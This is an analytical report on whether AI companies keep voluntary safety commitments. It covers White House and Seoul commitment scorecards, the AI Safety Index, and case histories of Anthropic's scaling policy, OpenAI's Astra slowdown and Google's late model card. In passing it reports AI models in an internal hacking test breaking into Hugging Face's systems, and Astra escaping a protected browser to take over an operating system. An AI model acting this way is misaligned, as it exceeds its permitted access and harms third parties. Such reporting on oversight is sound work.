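Promises worked well when punishment slowed the cheat a lot and the punisher only a little. In one version, punishment cuts the cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5 and the punisher's from 1 to 0.7, so the cheat falls behind. Punishers then became the most common type in the lower part of the range where interests conflict, and in the upper part most developers took precautions without promising. When punishment slowed both sides by the same amount, some cheats survived. Punishment by an outside institution gave similar results to punishment by the rival.

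The researchers also modelled punishing every developer that skipped precautions, whether or not it had made a promise. This discouraged risks that were worth taking in the model, so they preferred voluntary promises with penalties for breaking them. They stress that such promises differ from ordinary soft law because anyone who makes one also accepts the penalty.

Their case for letting developers opt out depends on the questionable assumption that a disaster hurts only developers, so the model's calculation of what is best for everyone leaves out the rest of the world. With the numbers above, the calculation favours skipping precautions even when the chance of a disaster is 30%. That might be sensible if the worst outcome were a failed product, but would be reckless if it were a pandemic. Counting harm to outsiders would leave far fewer cases in which a developer should be free to opt out.

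Other assumptions in the model make promises look easier to enforce than they are. Partners always notice cheating and can slow the cheat down. Han and colleagues suggest doing this by damaging the cheat's reputation, but it's not clear that this would slow a leading AI company much. Each race also has only two developers, each either safe or unsafe. In earlier work with more developers, the range of conditions in which self-interest alone produces caution disappeared. A later overview, *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022), reports the more hopeful finding that the conflict is much weaker when developers differ widely in their connections and influence.

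The model is an argument about incentives and contains no data on how companies behave. Its most useful lesson is that promises work better when someone can detect and punish breaches, which agrees with much of the evidence on treaties and industry codes.

### The case against the comparison

Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, gives four reasons to doubt that what works in medicine will work in AI. Doctors share an aim, the patient's health, and have a legal duty to put patients' interests first, while AI companies' main duty is to their shareholders. Medicine has had centuries to work out what a good doctor does. It also has well-tested ways to turn principles into daily practice, such as ethics committees and accreditation. Finally, doctors can lose their licences, while a software engineer who breaks a professional code might be expelled from an association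 but can usually go on working.

Mittelstadt was writing about broad ethical principles such as fairness, and some safety frameworks are much more specific. But a difference in motives could strengthen the argument. An AI company's main reason to break an important promise is the fear of falling behind competitors, and competition has little to do with why clinicians usually depart from guidelines. If the causes hardly overlap, even a perfect understanding of clinicians might be of little use for predicting what AI companies will do.

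This is a good reason not to assume that effects will be the same size in AI companies, or that a letter to one would have the same effect as the letter to English GPs. But the mechanisms may carry over, because several appear both in medicine and among companies with very different incentives. Dutch GPs more often followed advice that fitted their routines, and American chemical companies seem to have followed the parts of their code that were in their own interest. In British general practice, recorded performance changed more than care did, and members of the UN Global Compact did better on superficial measures than on costly ones. Mittelstadt also cites a pooled analysis of research on codes of conduct, which found that a code had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour unless the organisation enforced it and made it part of its culture.

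The reply doesn't apply to every mechanism. Comparison with top performers made doctors more careful, but an AI company that learns it is more cautious than its rivals may decide that it has to be less cautious to compete.

### Predictions that could fail

Outsiders cannot measure how much a company cares about safety, so the decision rule could explain almost any behaviour after the fact. The predictions below rely on things outsiders can at least partly check.

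1. AI companies will keep promises to publish documents and run tests much more often than promises to delay or halt a model. Only cases in which the conditions for a halt were met should count. The prediction fails if companies keep both kinds of promise about equally often.
2. When a promise becomes expensive, companies will more often rewrite or reinterpret it than openly break it. The prediction fails if they usually leave the wording alone and either accept the cost or admit a breach.
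3. Companies will be less willing to hold back a model when a close rival has released a similar one or is about to. The prediction fails if delays are just as common under that pressure.
4. Assessors with access inside a company will find weaker compliance than its own reports describe. The prediction fails if they mostly confirm those reports, provided that they could choose what to examine and publish what they found.
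5. As legal penalties for broken promises grow, companies will publish the required documents more reliably but make their promises vaguer and disclose less about risks that the law doesn't require them to report. The prediction fails if their promises become more precise and their disclosures more frank.

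## Scoring AI companies on their public record

People outside an AI company can't read its files the way a nurse reads patients' charts, so researchers who want to know whether companies keep their promises have mostly had to rely on what the companies publish. Several groups have used those documents to score the companies.

### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The White House did not set up a way to check whether the companies complied.

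Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the original wording. A company got a point only if its own publications up to the end of December 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. Leaks, news reports and outside analyses did not count.

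The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% (25 of the 30 points), followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%, although it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Try to make models misbehave before release (red-teaming) | 3 | 35% |
| Share information about risks with companies and governments | 4 | 53% |
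| Protect model weights from theft | 3 | 23% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Label audio and images made by AI | 4 | 92% |
| Report publicly on abilities, limits and risks | 7 | 64% |
| Research risks to society, and protect privacy and children | 4 | 55% |
| Use AI on major social problems and educate the public | 3 | 35% |

The paper's abstract gives an average of 17% for protecting model weights, not 23%. The difference comes from Palantir, which has no points for this commitment in one part of the paper and full marks in another. With either figure, protecting model weights has the lowest average of the eight commitments.

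Labelling AI-made content has the highest average score, partly because Wang and colleagues gave points by default to the half of the companies that made no models that produce audio or images. Anthropic got four points this way, and leaving out those four indicators would lower its score from 80% to 77%.

Companies did better on the parts of a commitment that placed little burden on them. All 16 belonged to a forum for sharing information, because all had joined a consortium set up by the US government's AI Safety Institute. But only OpenAI and Anthropic had shown that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the institute test their models. All 16 described what their models could do, which also helps sell the models, but only five published safety evaluations.

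### Working through one indicator

The companies' seventh commitment included "empowering trust and safety teams", the staff who deal with misuse of their products. Wang and colleagues gave a company a point if it publicly identified such a team and its documents showed the team had either adequate resources or the authority to act on risks.

Google and Inflection got the point because they had made trust and safety assessments part of their pre-launch process and had authorised their teams to use a full range of tools to block malicious users. The other 14 companies did not get it. Adobe described an AI ethics engineering team but gave no clear evidence of the team's power. Amazon described training employees on fairness and privacy, which is not the same as empowering a trust and safety team. Anthropic said that speeding up safety work was a central company-wide goal, but Wang and colleagues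 found no evidence that it had empowered such a team.

The result is 2 out of 16 companies, or 12.5%. This doesn't show that the other 14 neglect their safety staff, because "empower" could mean a bigger budget, a veto over launches or an invitation to a meeting. Vague recommendations caused the same difficulty in the Dutch study of GPs.

The vagueness also made scoring harder. Two of the researchers scored every question separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 (76%), and the whole team then settled the rest. Random answers with the same share of yeses as the final scores would agree about half the time, so 76% is respectable but not high. One indicator is worth 3.3 percentage points, so OpenAI's lead over Anthropic depends on a single yes-or-no judgement.

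### Early signers and members of the Frontier Model Forum

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for the safe development of the most capable AI, received the six highest scores. They averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. Companies that signed in July 2023 also did better, averaging 69%, compared with 45% for those that signed in September.

These comparisons are nearly the same, because six of the seven early signers are the Forum's six members. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37%, below the average for the companies that signed in September. One company is very little evidence, but its score doesn't support the idea that signing early makes a company keep its commitments.

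Companies also earned points directly for membership. Amazon and Anthropic, for example, each got two of their information-sharing points for belonging to the Forum. Two points are worth 6.7 percentage points, so points for membership could account for up to a fifth of the 34-percentage-point gap between members and non-members.

A bigger problem is that nobody scored the companies before they signed. The automated part of the search asked what each company had done since the start of 2023, so it could credit a company for actions taken months before it made any promise. The text that the first group signed named models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Amazon as examples, which suggests that the White House had those companies' work in mind. Wang and colleagues suspected that the early signers' business practices already fitted the commitments better than later signers' did. The same selection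 effect made the IMF's Article VIII hard to assess, and here there aren't even any non-signers for comparison.

### Three recommendations for better commitments

Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments state precisely the goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. The promise to reward outsiders for reporting flaws lacked this precision. A year after the first companies signed, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported that Google, Microsoft and Meta ran reward programmes that technically met the commitment but excluded jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. All three later received the point for including AI systems in their programmes.

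Precise wording doesn't guarantee compliance, though. The commitments explicitly mentioned testing whether a model could copy itself, but Transformer reported that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to do this. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous hacking, which could be a step towards self-copying. In the later scoring, only OpenAI and Anthropic had tested for every risk the commitments listed.

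The second recommendation was to fit commitments to each company's business. All 16 companies promised to protect model weights, including some that mostly don't develop models. The 2024 White House commitments on sexual images made without consent were better tailored, with different duties for Meta and Microsoft because they run different services.

Finally, Wang and colleagues wanted the public to be able to check compliance. Six months after signing, a company could publish a report that lists what it had done under each commitment and whether it would have done the same without signing. Companies would be poor judges of that last point, but even a biased answer would be more information than anyone has now. Anthropic already had a web page matching its actions to its commitments.

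Without such evidence, companies can just say they have met their commitments. Meta said it had met the commitment to share information because it published material about its models. Wang and colleagues did not count this, because they gave points only for sharing that went beyond public disclosure. Meta still earned three of the four points for that commitment in other ways. Salesforce cited a reward programme for finding security flaws but did not get the point, because it did not say that the programme covered its AI systems.

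### Who kept the Seoul promise to publish

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024 repeated several of the White House promises, such as red-teaming and protecting model weights. The main addition was a promise to publish a safety framework by the next international AI summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025. Observers could therefore check whether each company had published a framework on time.

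An early commentary, *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, called the promise close to the best one could have hoped for. Its author also complained that people paid almost no attention to what was in the existing frameworks or whether companies followed them.

When the deadline arrived, The Midas Project (2025), which tracks AI companies' promises, found that most of the original 16 signers, including Mistral AI, Meta and xAI, had failed to meet every part of the commitment. That same month, the UK government added further signers to its official page for the commitments, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

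The count had improved by December 2025, when METR listed twelve frameworks, ten of them from the original 16 companies, including Meta and xAI. The ten months between the two trackers' counts explain part of the difference. Their criteria may also have contributed, since METR checked whether a framework existed, while The Midas Project also checked whether it contained everything the company had promised.

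Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) still had no framework in the summer of 2026, more than two years after signing the commitments, which included no penalty for not having one.

### Scoring the frameworks themselves

A framework is easier to publish if it contains few commitments. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed the commitments in the twelve published frameworks, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it decides who is responsible.

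Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. The frameworks left out much, or stated it too vaguely for a reader to predict what a company would do or to tell afterwards whether it had kept its commitments.

The low score of 34% compares companies that have been doing this for a couple of years with industries that have had decades of practice. Comparing the companies with each other is fairer. A framework that took the best practice on each point from the twelve would score 54%, three times the median. Companies can't easily argue that those practices are impossible to commit to, since at least one rival has already committed to each of them, though it may not be carrying them out.

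A company's score depends heavily on the criteria used. In 2023, a group of 15 academics and other experts, writing for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, compared six companies' safety policies with 42 practices that the UK government had recommended. No company met more than 82% of them. In 2025, the nonprofit SaferAI rated company frameworks on 65 criteria. According to Semafor, 0% on SaferAI's scale means a framework does not mention a practice, and 100% means the company has implemented it in an exemplary way. Few first attempts would do well on such a scale. SaferAI's test was much harder than the 2023 one, so the fall in the top score from 82% to 34% doesn't mean that the best policies got worse.

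### The AI Safety Index

In July 2026, the US public radio station WBUR reported that leading AI companies had backed away from some of their safety commitments (*Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds*, 2026). The story drew on the fourth edition of the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, particularly AI.

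The institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, using 37 indicators in six areas, from risk assessment to whistleblower protection. Most of the evidence was public, but the staff also sent each company a survey. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, graded each company from A to F in the areas they knew best. The experts decided for themselves how much each indicator mattered. The institute averaged their grades within each area, and then across the six areas.

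The table gives the overall results and the grades in two of the areas. "Existential safety" covers plans and research for keeping control of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

| Company | Overall grade (score out of 4.3) | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B− | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | D | Yes |
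| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C− | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | D− (0.88) | D− | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.87) | D− | F | No |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | F | No |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | No |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | No |

The news reports focused on promises to pause. According to the index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to stop unilaterally if a model approached a danger threshold, in some cases by making the pause depend on what competitors do. One of the experts thought Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. Axios's *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interpreted the index as a sign that the voluntary system had begun to weaken before governments had replaced it with anything durable.

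This finding is more reliable than most of the grades, because anyone can check it by comparing a company's old framework with its new one. It also fits the prediction that companies will rewrite a burdensome promise more often than they openly break it. But a weaker promise doesn't show that a company has released a model it would otherwise have held back.

The experts also objected that published thresholds were rarely quantitative and that few frameworks gave an independent person or body the power to stop a release. For example, OpenAI's leaders can overrule its internal safety advisory group, and xAI's framework names nobody with authority to decide.

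The grades themselves need more caution, because the five companies that answered the survey are also the top five in the ranking. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, but answering also gives the experts more to credit, and taking part is itself one of the indicators. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh when it did not return the survey for the first time since the original edition, so some of that fall may reflect the missing survey rather than worse practice.

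One indicator records whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe. A company could be very careful with its models and still disagree with that policy.

Comparisons over time are also imperfect. The institute kept 35 indicators from the previous edition but added one on serious incidents and one on military use, and the panel had one new expert. Anthropic had the top grade, a C+, in both summer 2025 and summer 2026, which could mean that its practices did not change or that they improved while the experts came to expect more.

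Some details are more informative than the grades. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (Summer 2025) credited Anthropic with the only trials that tested whether an AI model made human volunteers more capable of causing biological harm. A year later, the institute found no such trials by any company on the main models it examined. Companies may have run them on other models or without telling anyone. If they did not, no company was still running the most direct test of one of the main dangers, even as models became much more capable.

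### Whether companies act on outside findings

Scorecards usually reward a company for letting outsiders test its models. In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Belfer Center, November 2026), Casper, Singh and colleagues examined what happens after outsiders find a problem. They collected 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, academics and specialist organisations from March 2023 to August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 separate findings about leading models.

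The researchers classified 211 of these as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might count as a credible hazard under AI companies' own safety frameworks. Using the companies' frameworks makes the test fairer, because it judges companies by the kinds of risk they have said they care about. The researchers then looked for a response to the 179 findings that met their criteria for significant risk.

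A response counted if it was specific and proportionate, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company also had to document it publicly and say explicitly that it was responding to the finding. Casper and colleagues found no such response for 154 of the 179 findings (86%). Governments and other policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

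Because only explicitly attributed responses count, a company that read a report, fixed the problem and said nothing would be scored as not having responded. If companies had quietly fixed half of the 154 problems, to take a hypothetical figure, the share of findings with a real response would be 57% instead of 14%. Companies have some reason to keep quiet, since announcing a fix means admitting to a fault. Some findings may also have been mistaken, or concerned a model that the company was about to replace.

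The study is therefore good evidence that the public usually can't tell whether companies ignore outside evaluators, but weak evidence that companies do ignore them. Even evaluators with early access may not know whether they are being ignored. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute could not properly test the final version of the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and that companies have no obligation to listen to such evaluators.

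Feedback changed clinicians' behaviour more when it came with a target and an action plan. Casper and colleagues compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and made a related proposal for formal procedures for giving evaluators access, responding to their findings, fixing problems and checking the fixes.

### Missing documents and missing actions

Public documents are enough to check whether a company has kept a promise to publish. If Mistral promised to publish a framework and hasn't, it has not kept its promise. Only one of the eight White House commitments, the one on public reporting, promised the public any information, so its average of 64% is close to a real adherence rate. The other seven averages measure how often companies both did something and published evidence of it.

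For those seven, a missing document does not prove inaction. Anthropic got no point for limiting access to its model weights because its policy described tools for controlling access without specifically saying they covered the weights. Anthropic very likely does limit which employees can copy them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that companies have good reasons not to describe their security in detail, though at least one company published enough to satisfy each security indicator.

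A published document also doesn't prove that a company has acted. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some of the abuse. Yes-or-no indicators also can't distinguish a week of testing from six months. OpenAI got full marks for red-teaming, although a whistleblower had told the *Washington Post* that the company rushed its internal tests of GPT-4o and planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe.

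The two errors can partly cancel out, which makes an average hard to interpret. Suppose 12 of 16 companies restrict access to their weights but only six of them say so, and one of the other four publishes a policy of restricting access that it doesn't follow. Seven companies would get points, for a score of 44%, although 75% actually restrict access. If all 16 published such a policy the next year, the score would rise to 100% even if there were no change in who could copy the weights.

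The Future of Life Institute says it has to assume companies' official reports are truthful, and that it often can't tell poor practice from poor disclosure. Medical researchers could estimate such errors by sending actors to see doctors or by filming operations. None of these scorecards includes a comparable check on what AI companies write about themselves.

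## Case histories: what AI companies did when a commitment became costly

AI companies have seldom had to delay products or research to follow their safety frameworks. The best-documented cases up to December 2026 are a pledge that Anthropic withdrew, work that OpenAI paused and a safety report that Google published late.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 paired each capability threshold with a set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). Anthropic would pause development and deployment if a model was about to reach a threshold before the matching safeguards were ready. Williams and Freund quote Anthropic describing the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause a catastrophe, unless it had measures in place to keep the risk acceptable. Version 2.1, from March 2025, allowed the company to deploy a model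 if it was far enough below the thresholds, or if it had passed one and the stricter safeguards were already working.

The policy also had an escape clause in a footnote. Under the 2023 version, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The October 2024 version made the clause much easier to invoke. Anthropic could now reduce its safeguards if another developer had passed one of the thresholds, or soon would, without equivalent protection, and it would then also press the US government to regulate.

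The policy did lead to real work. In May 2025 Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution, without having established that its model had crossed the threshold that requires them. The safeguards include classifiers that screen users' requests and the model's answers for help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic says it developed better classifiers to comply with the policy. A company would probably say that anyway, but no obvious accident or scandal explains the timing, so this is fairly good evidence that the framework changed the company's behaviour. It was not a severe test, because Anthropic also says the safeguards came at a reasonable cost.

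That same month, Anthropic narrowed the security standard it was about to apply. The standard had already excluded the most sophisticated employees working for a foreign state, and it now excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards, and that few employees could steal a model. That may well be right, but the timing of the change was convenient for Anthropic.

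Several other revisions also made the policy less demanding.

| Date | Change | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Replaced a fixed safety margin between tests and thresholds with general requirements | The science of testing could not support a precise margin |
| March 2025 | Dropped the promise to define tests for the next safety level in advance | Thresholds do not come in neat levels |
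| May 2025 | Excluded all sophisticated insiders from the ASL-3 security standard | Few employees could steal a model |
| February 2026 | Removed the pledge to pause | Pausing alone could make the world less safe |
| July 2026 | Specified that AI speeding up research does not meet the threshold if overall progress is steady or slowing | The threshold is meant to detect runaway acceleration |

Anthropic had failed to meet the first of these requirements before changing it. When it published the new version, it disclosed that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish the margin. Not every revision loosened the policy. Anthropic added thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research in October 2024, and in April 2026 it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to keep the company to its public mission, the power to request outside reviews.

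### Why Anthropic withdrew the pledge

By early 2026, Anthropic's models were getting close to another threshold, the ability to do all the work of an entry-level AI researcher. If a model crossed it, Anthropic would have to write an "affirmative case" identifying the most pressing risks from a model with bad goals and explaining how it had reduced them. On 10 February Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and depended on more subjective judgements than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed the threshold, the affirmative case requirement and the pledge to pause.

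Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he had been pushing for the change for about a year, so it was not a sudden response to one model, though the timing looks bad. Outsiders therefore spent much of that year relying on a pledge that someone influential inside the company was trying to remove.

Anthropic mainly defends itself by citing a collective-action problem. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The company acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

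Anthropic had two further reasons. The first was that some of the strongest safeguards may be beyond any single company. The research organisation RAND has described a level of security that would stop top-priority operations by the most capable states, and considers it currently impossible. The second was that the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but it could not conclude from these tests that the risk was high. Laboratory trials gave unclear results and took so long that better models were available by the end.

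The collective-action argument is strongest against a long pause to meet a standard nobody can meet. It is weaker against a delay of a month or two, or safeguards Anthropic could afford. It also depends on Anthropic being more careful than the companies that would overtake it. Each company in a race can believe it is the more careful one, and if they all act on that belief, nobody pauses.

Williams and Freund, who work at the research organisation GovAI, first reacted negatively to the new version of Anthropic's policy but came to see it more favourably. They thought Anthropic had been unlikely to pause anyway. The old policy also gave the company a reason to avoid declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger very costly safeguards. They therefore preferred that Anthropic say honestly what it would do rather than make a pledge it would not keep. But they thought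 it could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, and they feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse. The finding a few months later that four leading companies had weakened their pledges is consistent with that concern, but it doesn't show that the others copied Anthropic.

Some critics felt that Anthropic had misled them about how binding the pledge was. Karnofsky partly conceded this, writing that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that the company was responsible for that impression. Anthropic did not openly break the pledge. It had always reserved the right to change the policy, and it did so before it had to choose between pausing and breaking the pledge. But such a pledge is mainly meant to reassure people about what a company will do when pausing is expensive,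 and it offers little reassurance if the company can withdraw it shortly beforehand.

### What replaced it

Anthropic still promises to maintain safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3, whatever its rivals do. It now also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists goals with target dates, and a Risk Report every three to six months. The August *Risk Report* (2026) has more than 60 pages on the danger that Anthropic's models might act against the company's wishes.

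The Roadmap goals are explicitly not hard commitments, but Anthropic has met some of them. By April 2026 it had started several ambitious security research projects. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, in October it completed an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards, almost three months early. The goal was for the system to do at least as well as all the outsiders in Anthropic's reward programme combined, and the company had been only moderately confident of succeeding. Anthropic set the goal and judged the result itself. The case suggests that a public target can work without a penalty, at least for research that the company wants to do anyway.

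The promise to delay now applies only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the new threshold for automating AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have such a model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
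| There is strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk | To delay as needed until its own precautions are at least as good |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

Neither of Anthropic's promises to delay applies in a close race against at least one careless competitor. This is probably when outsiders would most want a company to hold back, and also when Anthropic thinks holding back alone would do the least good. The company says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too, but has not promised to.

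### Crossing the research threshold

Either of two developments would meet the new threshold. The first is that Anthropic's models become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is that Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the speed of AI progress, plausibly because of automation, that seems likely to lead to further acceleration. At double speed, two years' progress takes one year. For example, if computing power and algorithms each normally improve threefold in a year, the combined gain is ninefold in a normal year and about 81-fold (9 × 9) at double speed.

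On 10 November 2026, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its stock market flotation that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that the company had activated part of its policy. The Future of Life Institute and its chair, Max Tegmark, criticised Anthropic for racing towards AI that can build itself.

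The policy calls for systematic tests of models' behaviour, security research, Risk Reports with outside review, and comprehensive records of AI development that AI systems search for signs of trouble. It doesn't require Anthropic to stop at this point, whereas the policy in force until February would have required a pause at roughly this level if the matching safeguards weren't ready. On 2 December Anthropic still listed version 3.4, from July, as the current policy, so it had not rewritten the rules again after crossing the threshold.

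Anthropic's other statements make a unilateral pause look unlikely. Fortune (2026) reports that in June the company supported a pause only if several leading companies in more than one country stopped under the same conditions. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), called pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He proposed laws to limit the speed of development and said Anthropic had taken first steps towards following them voluntarily. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company also plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of research.

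Under the collective-action argument, we would expect a company to call for rules that bind everyone. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets Anthropic's original filing as a message to investors that the company will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. If that is right, the company is trying to reach the threshold, and stopping there would be extremely expensive.

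### OpenAI restricts its own model

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced a revision with an escape clause, under which OpenAI might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. AINews interpreted the clause as a sign of growing competitive pressure in *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*.

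A critical commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, found the new version better organised but objected that the sections on safeguards did not say how sure the company had to be that the safeguards worked. It was also particularly concerned about the cybersecurity thresholds. Sixteen months later, one of those thresholds became the first to seriously disrupt OpenAI's work.

In July 2026, an internal OpenAI test of hacking ability went wrong, and the models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then decided case by case which work could safely resume. It also paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) of its latest models intended for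 release.

Meanwhile, OpenAI was testing a new model called Astra, which had played no part in the break-in. On 6 August the company concluded that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published the next day, gives two ways for a model to reach that level:

- finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws, of all levels of severity, in many well-protected critical systems without human help
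- devising and carrying out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal

OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required the slowdown and that OpenAI had voluntarily told the White House about it. Axios said this could be the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing work on its own model because of cybersecurity concerns.

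OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company's new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. Staff were expected to pause the activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was a false alarm. On 18 August, OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as was a significant share of the work involving Astra.

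The large run restarted on 28 August. Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model had reached the Critical level. In tests, Astra had broken out of a well-protected web browser and taken full control of an operating system. In the same announcement, OpenAI judged its safeguards sufficient for release. It initially limited the most advanced hacking features to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) noted that this would also prevent some legitimate defensive work. By October, people outside the company were using GPT-6 Astra.

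OpenAI acted while the evidence was still uncertain, told the public within a day and accepted substantial costs, all of which a sceptic might not have predicted. It did not invoke the clause about rivals in any of its three announcements.

But the framework left the final decision to OpenAI, which first suspected that the model was Critical and, 26 days later, declared it safe enough to release. In a test of attempts to get forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards may have stopped the remaining 8.5%. Whether that "sufficiently" reduces the risk is a matter of judgement, and the critic had made much the same complaint in 2025.

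### Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google's case involves a much less demanding promise. In its 2023 White House commitments, Google agreed to publish reports, including safety evaluation results, for all significant new models within the commitments' scope. On 25 March 2025, it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most intelligent AI model, without such a report. Within a week, anyone could use the model for free.

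In early April, Google told the news site TechCrunch that the release was "experimental", that it had already done the safety testing, and that it would publish a model card, a document describing a model and its tests, when the model became generally available. Google published a short model card on 16 April, 22 days after the release, and a more detailed version on 28 April. Google did not mention its own safety framework in the first version, and experts told TechCrunch that this version contained too little information to judge the model's safety.

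In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its international safety commitments. Google told Time magazine that it was fulfilling the commitments and that its models go through rigorous safety checks.

Google's justification relied heavily on the word "experimental". Testing an unfinished model on a few hundred volunteers is different from releasing it to the public, and the label doesn't change the risks of a public release. If Google had already completed the tests, publishing a summary with the model would have taken little effort. The company was most likely in a hurry and did not treat the report as a condition of release, though outsiders could not easily have distinguished this from deliberate concealment.

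### Clear triggers, high costs and public evidence

The table lists Anthropic's adoption of safeguards in 2025 separately from its withdrawal of the pledge because the company behaved very differently in the two cases.

| Case | Clarity of the trigger | Cost of complying | What outsiders could see | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards, 2025 | Ambiguous test results | Moderate | Mainly what Anthropic reported | Adopted them, after narrowing the security standard |
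| Anthropic's pledge to pause, 2026 | Increasingly subjective | Potentially very high | Every change of wording | Withdrew the pledge |
| OpenAI's Astra, 2026 | Fairly clear, once Astra could break into protected systems | High but temporary | Mainly what OpenAI reported | Delayed work, then released the model |
| Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 | Clear, apart from the meaning of "experimental" | Low | That the report was missing | Published it late |

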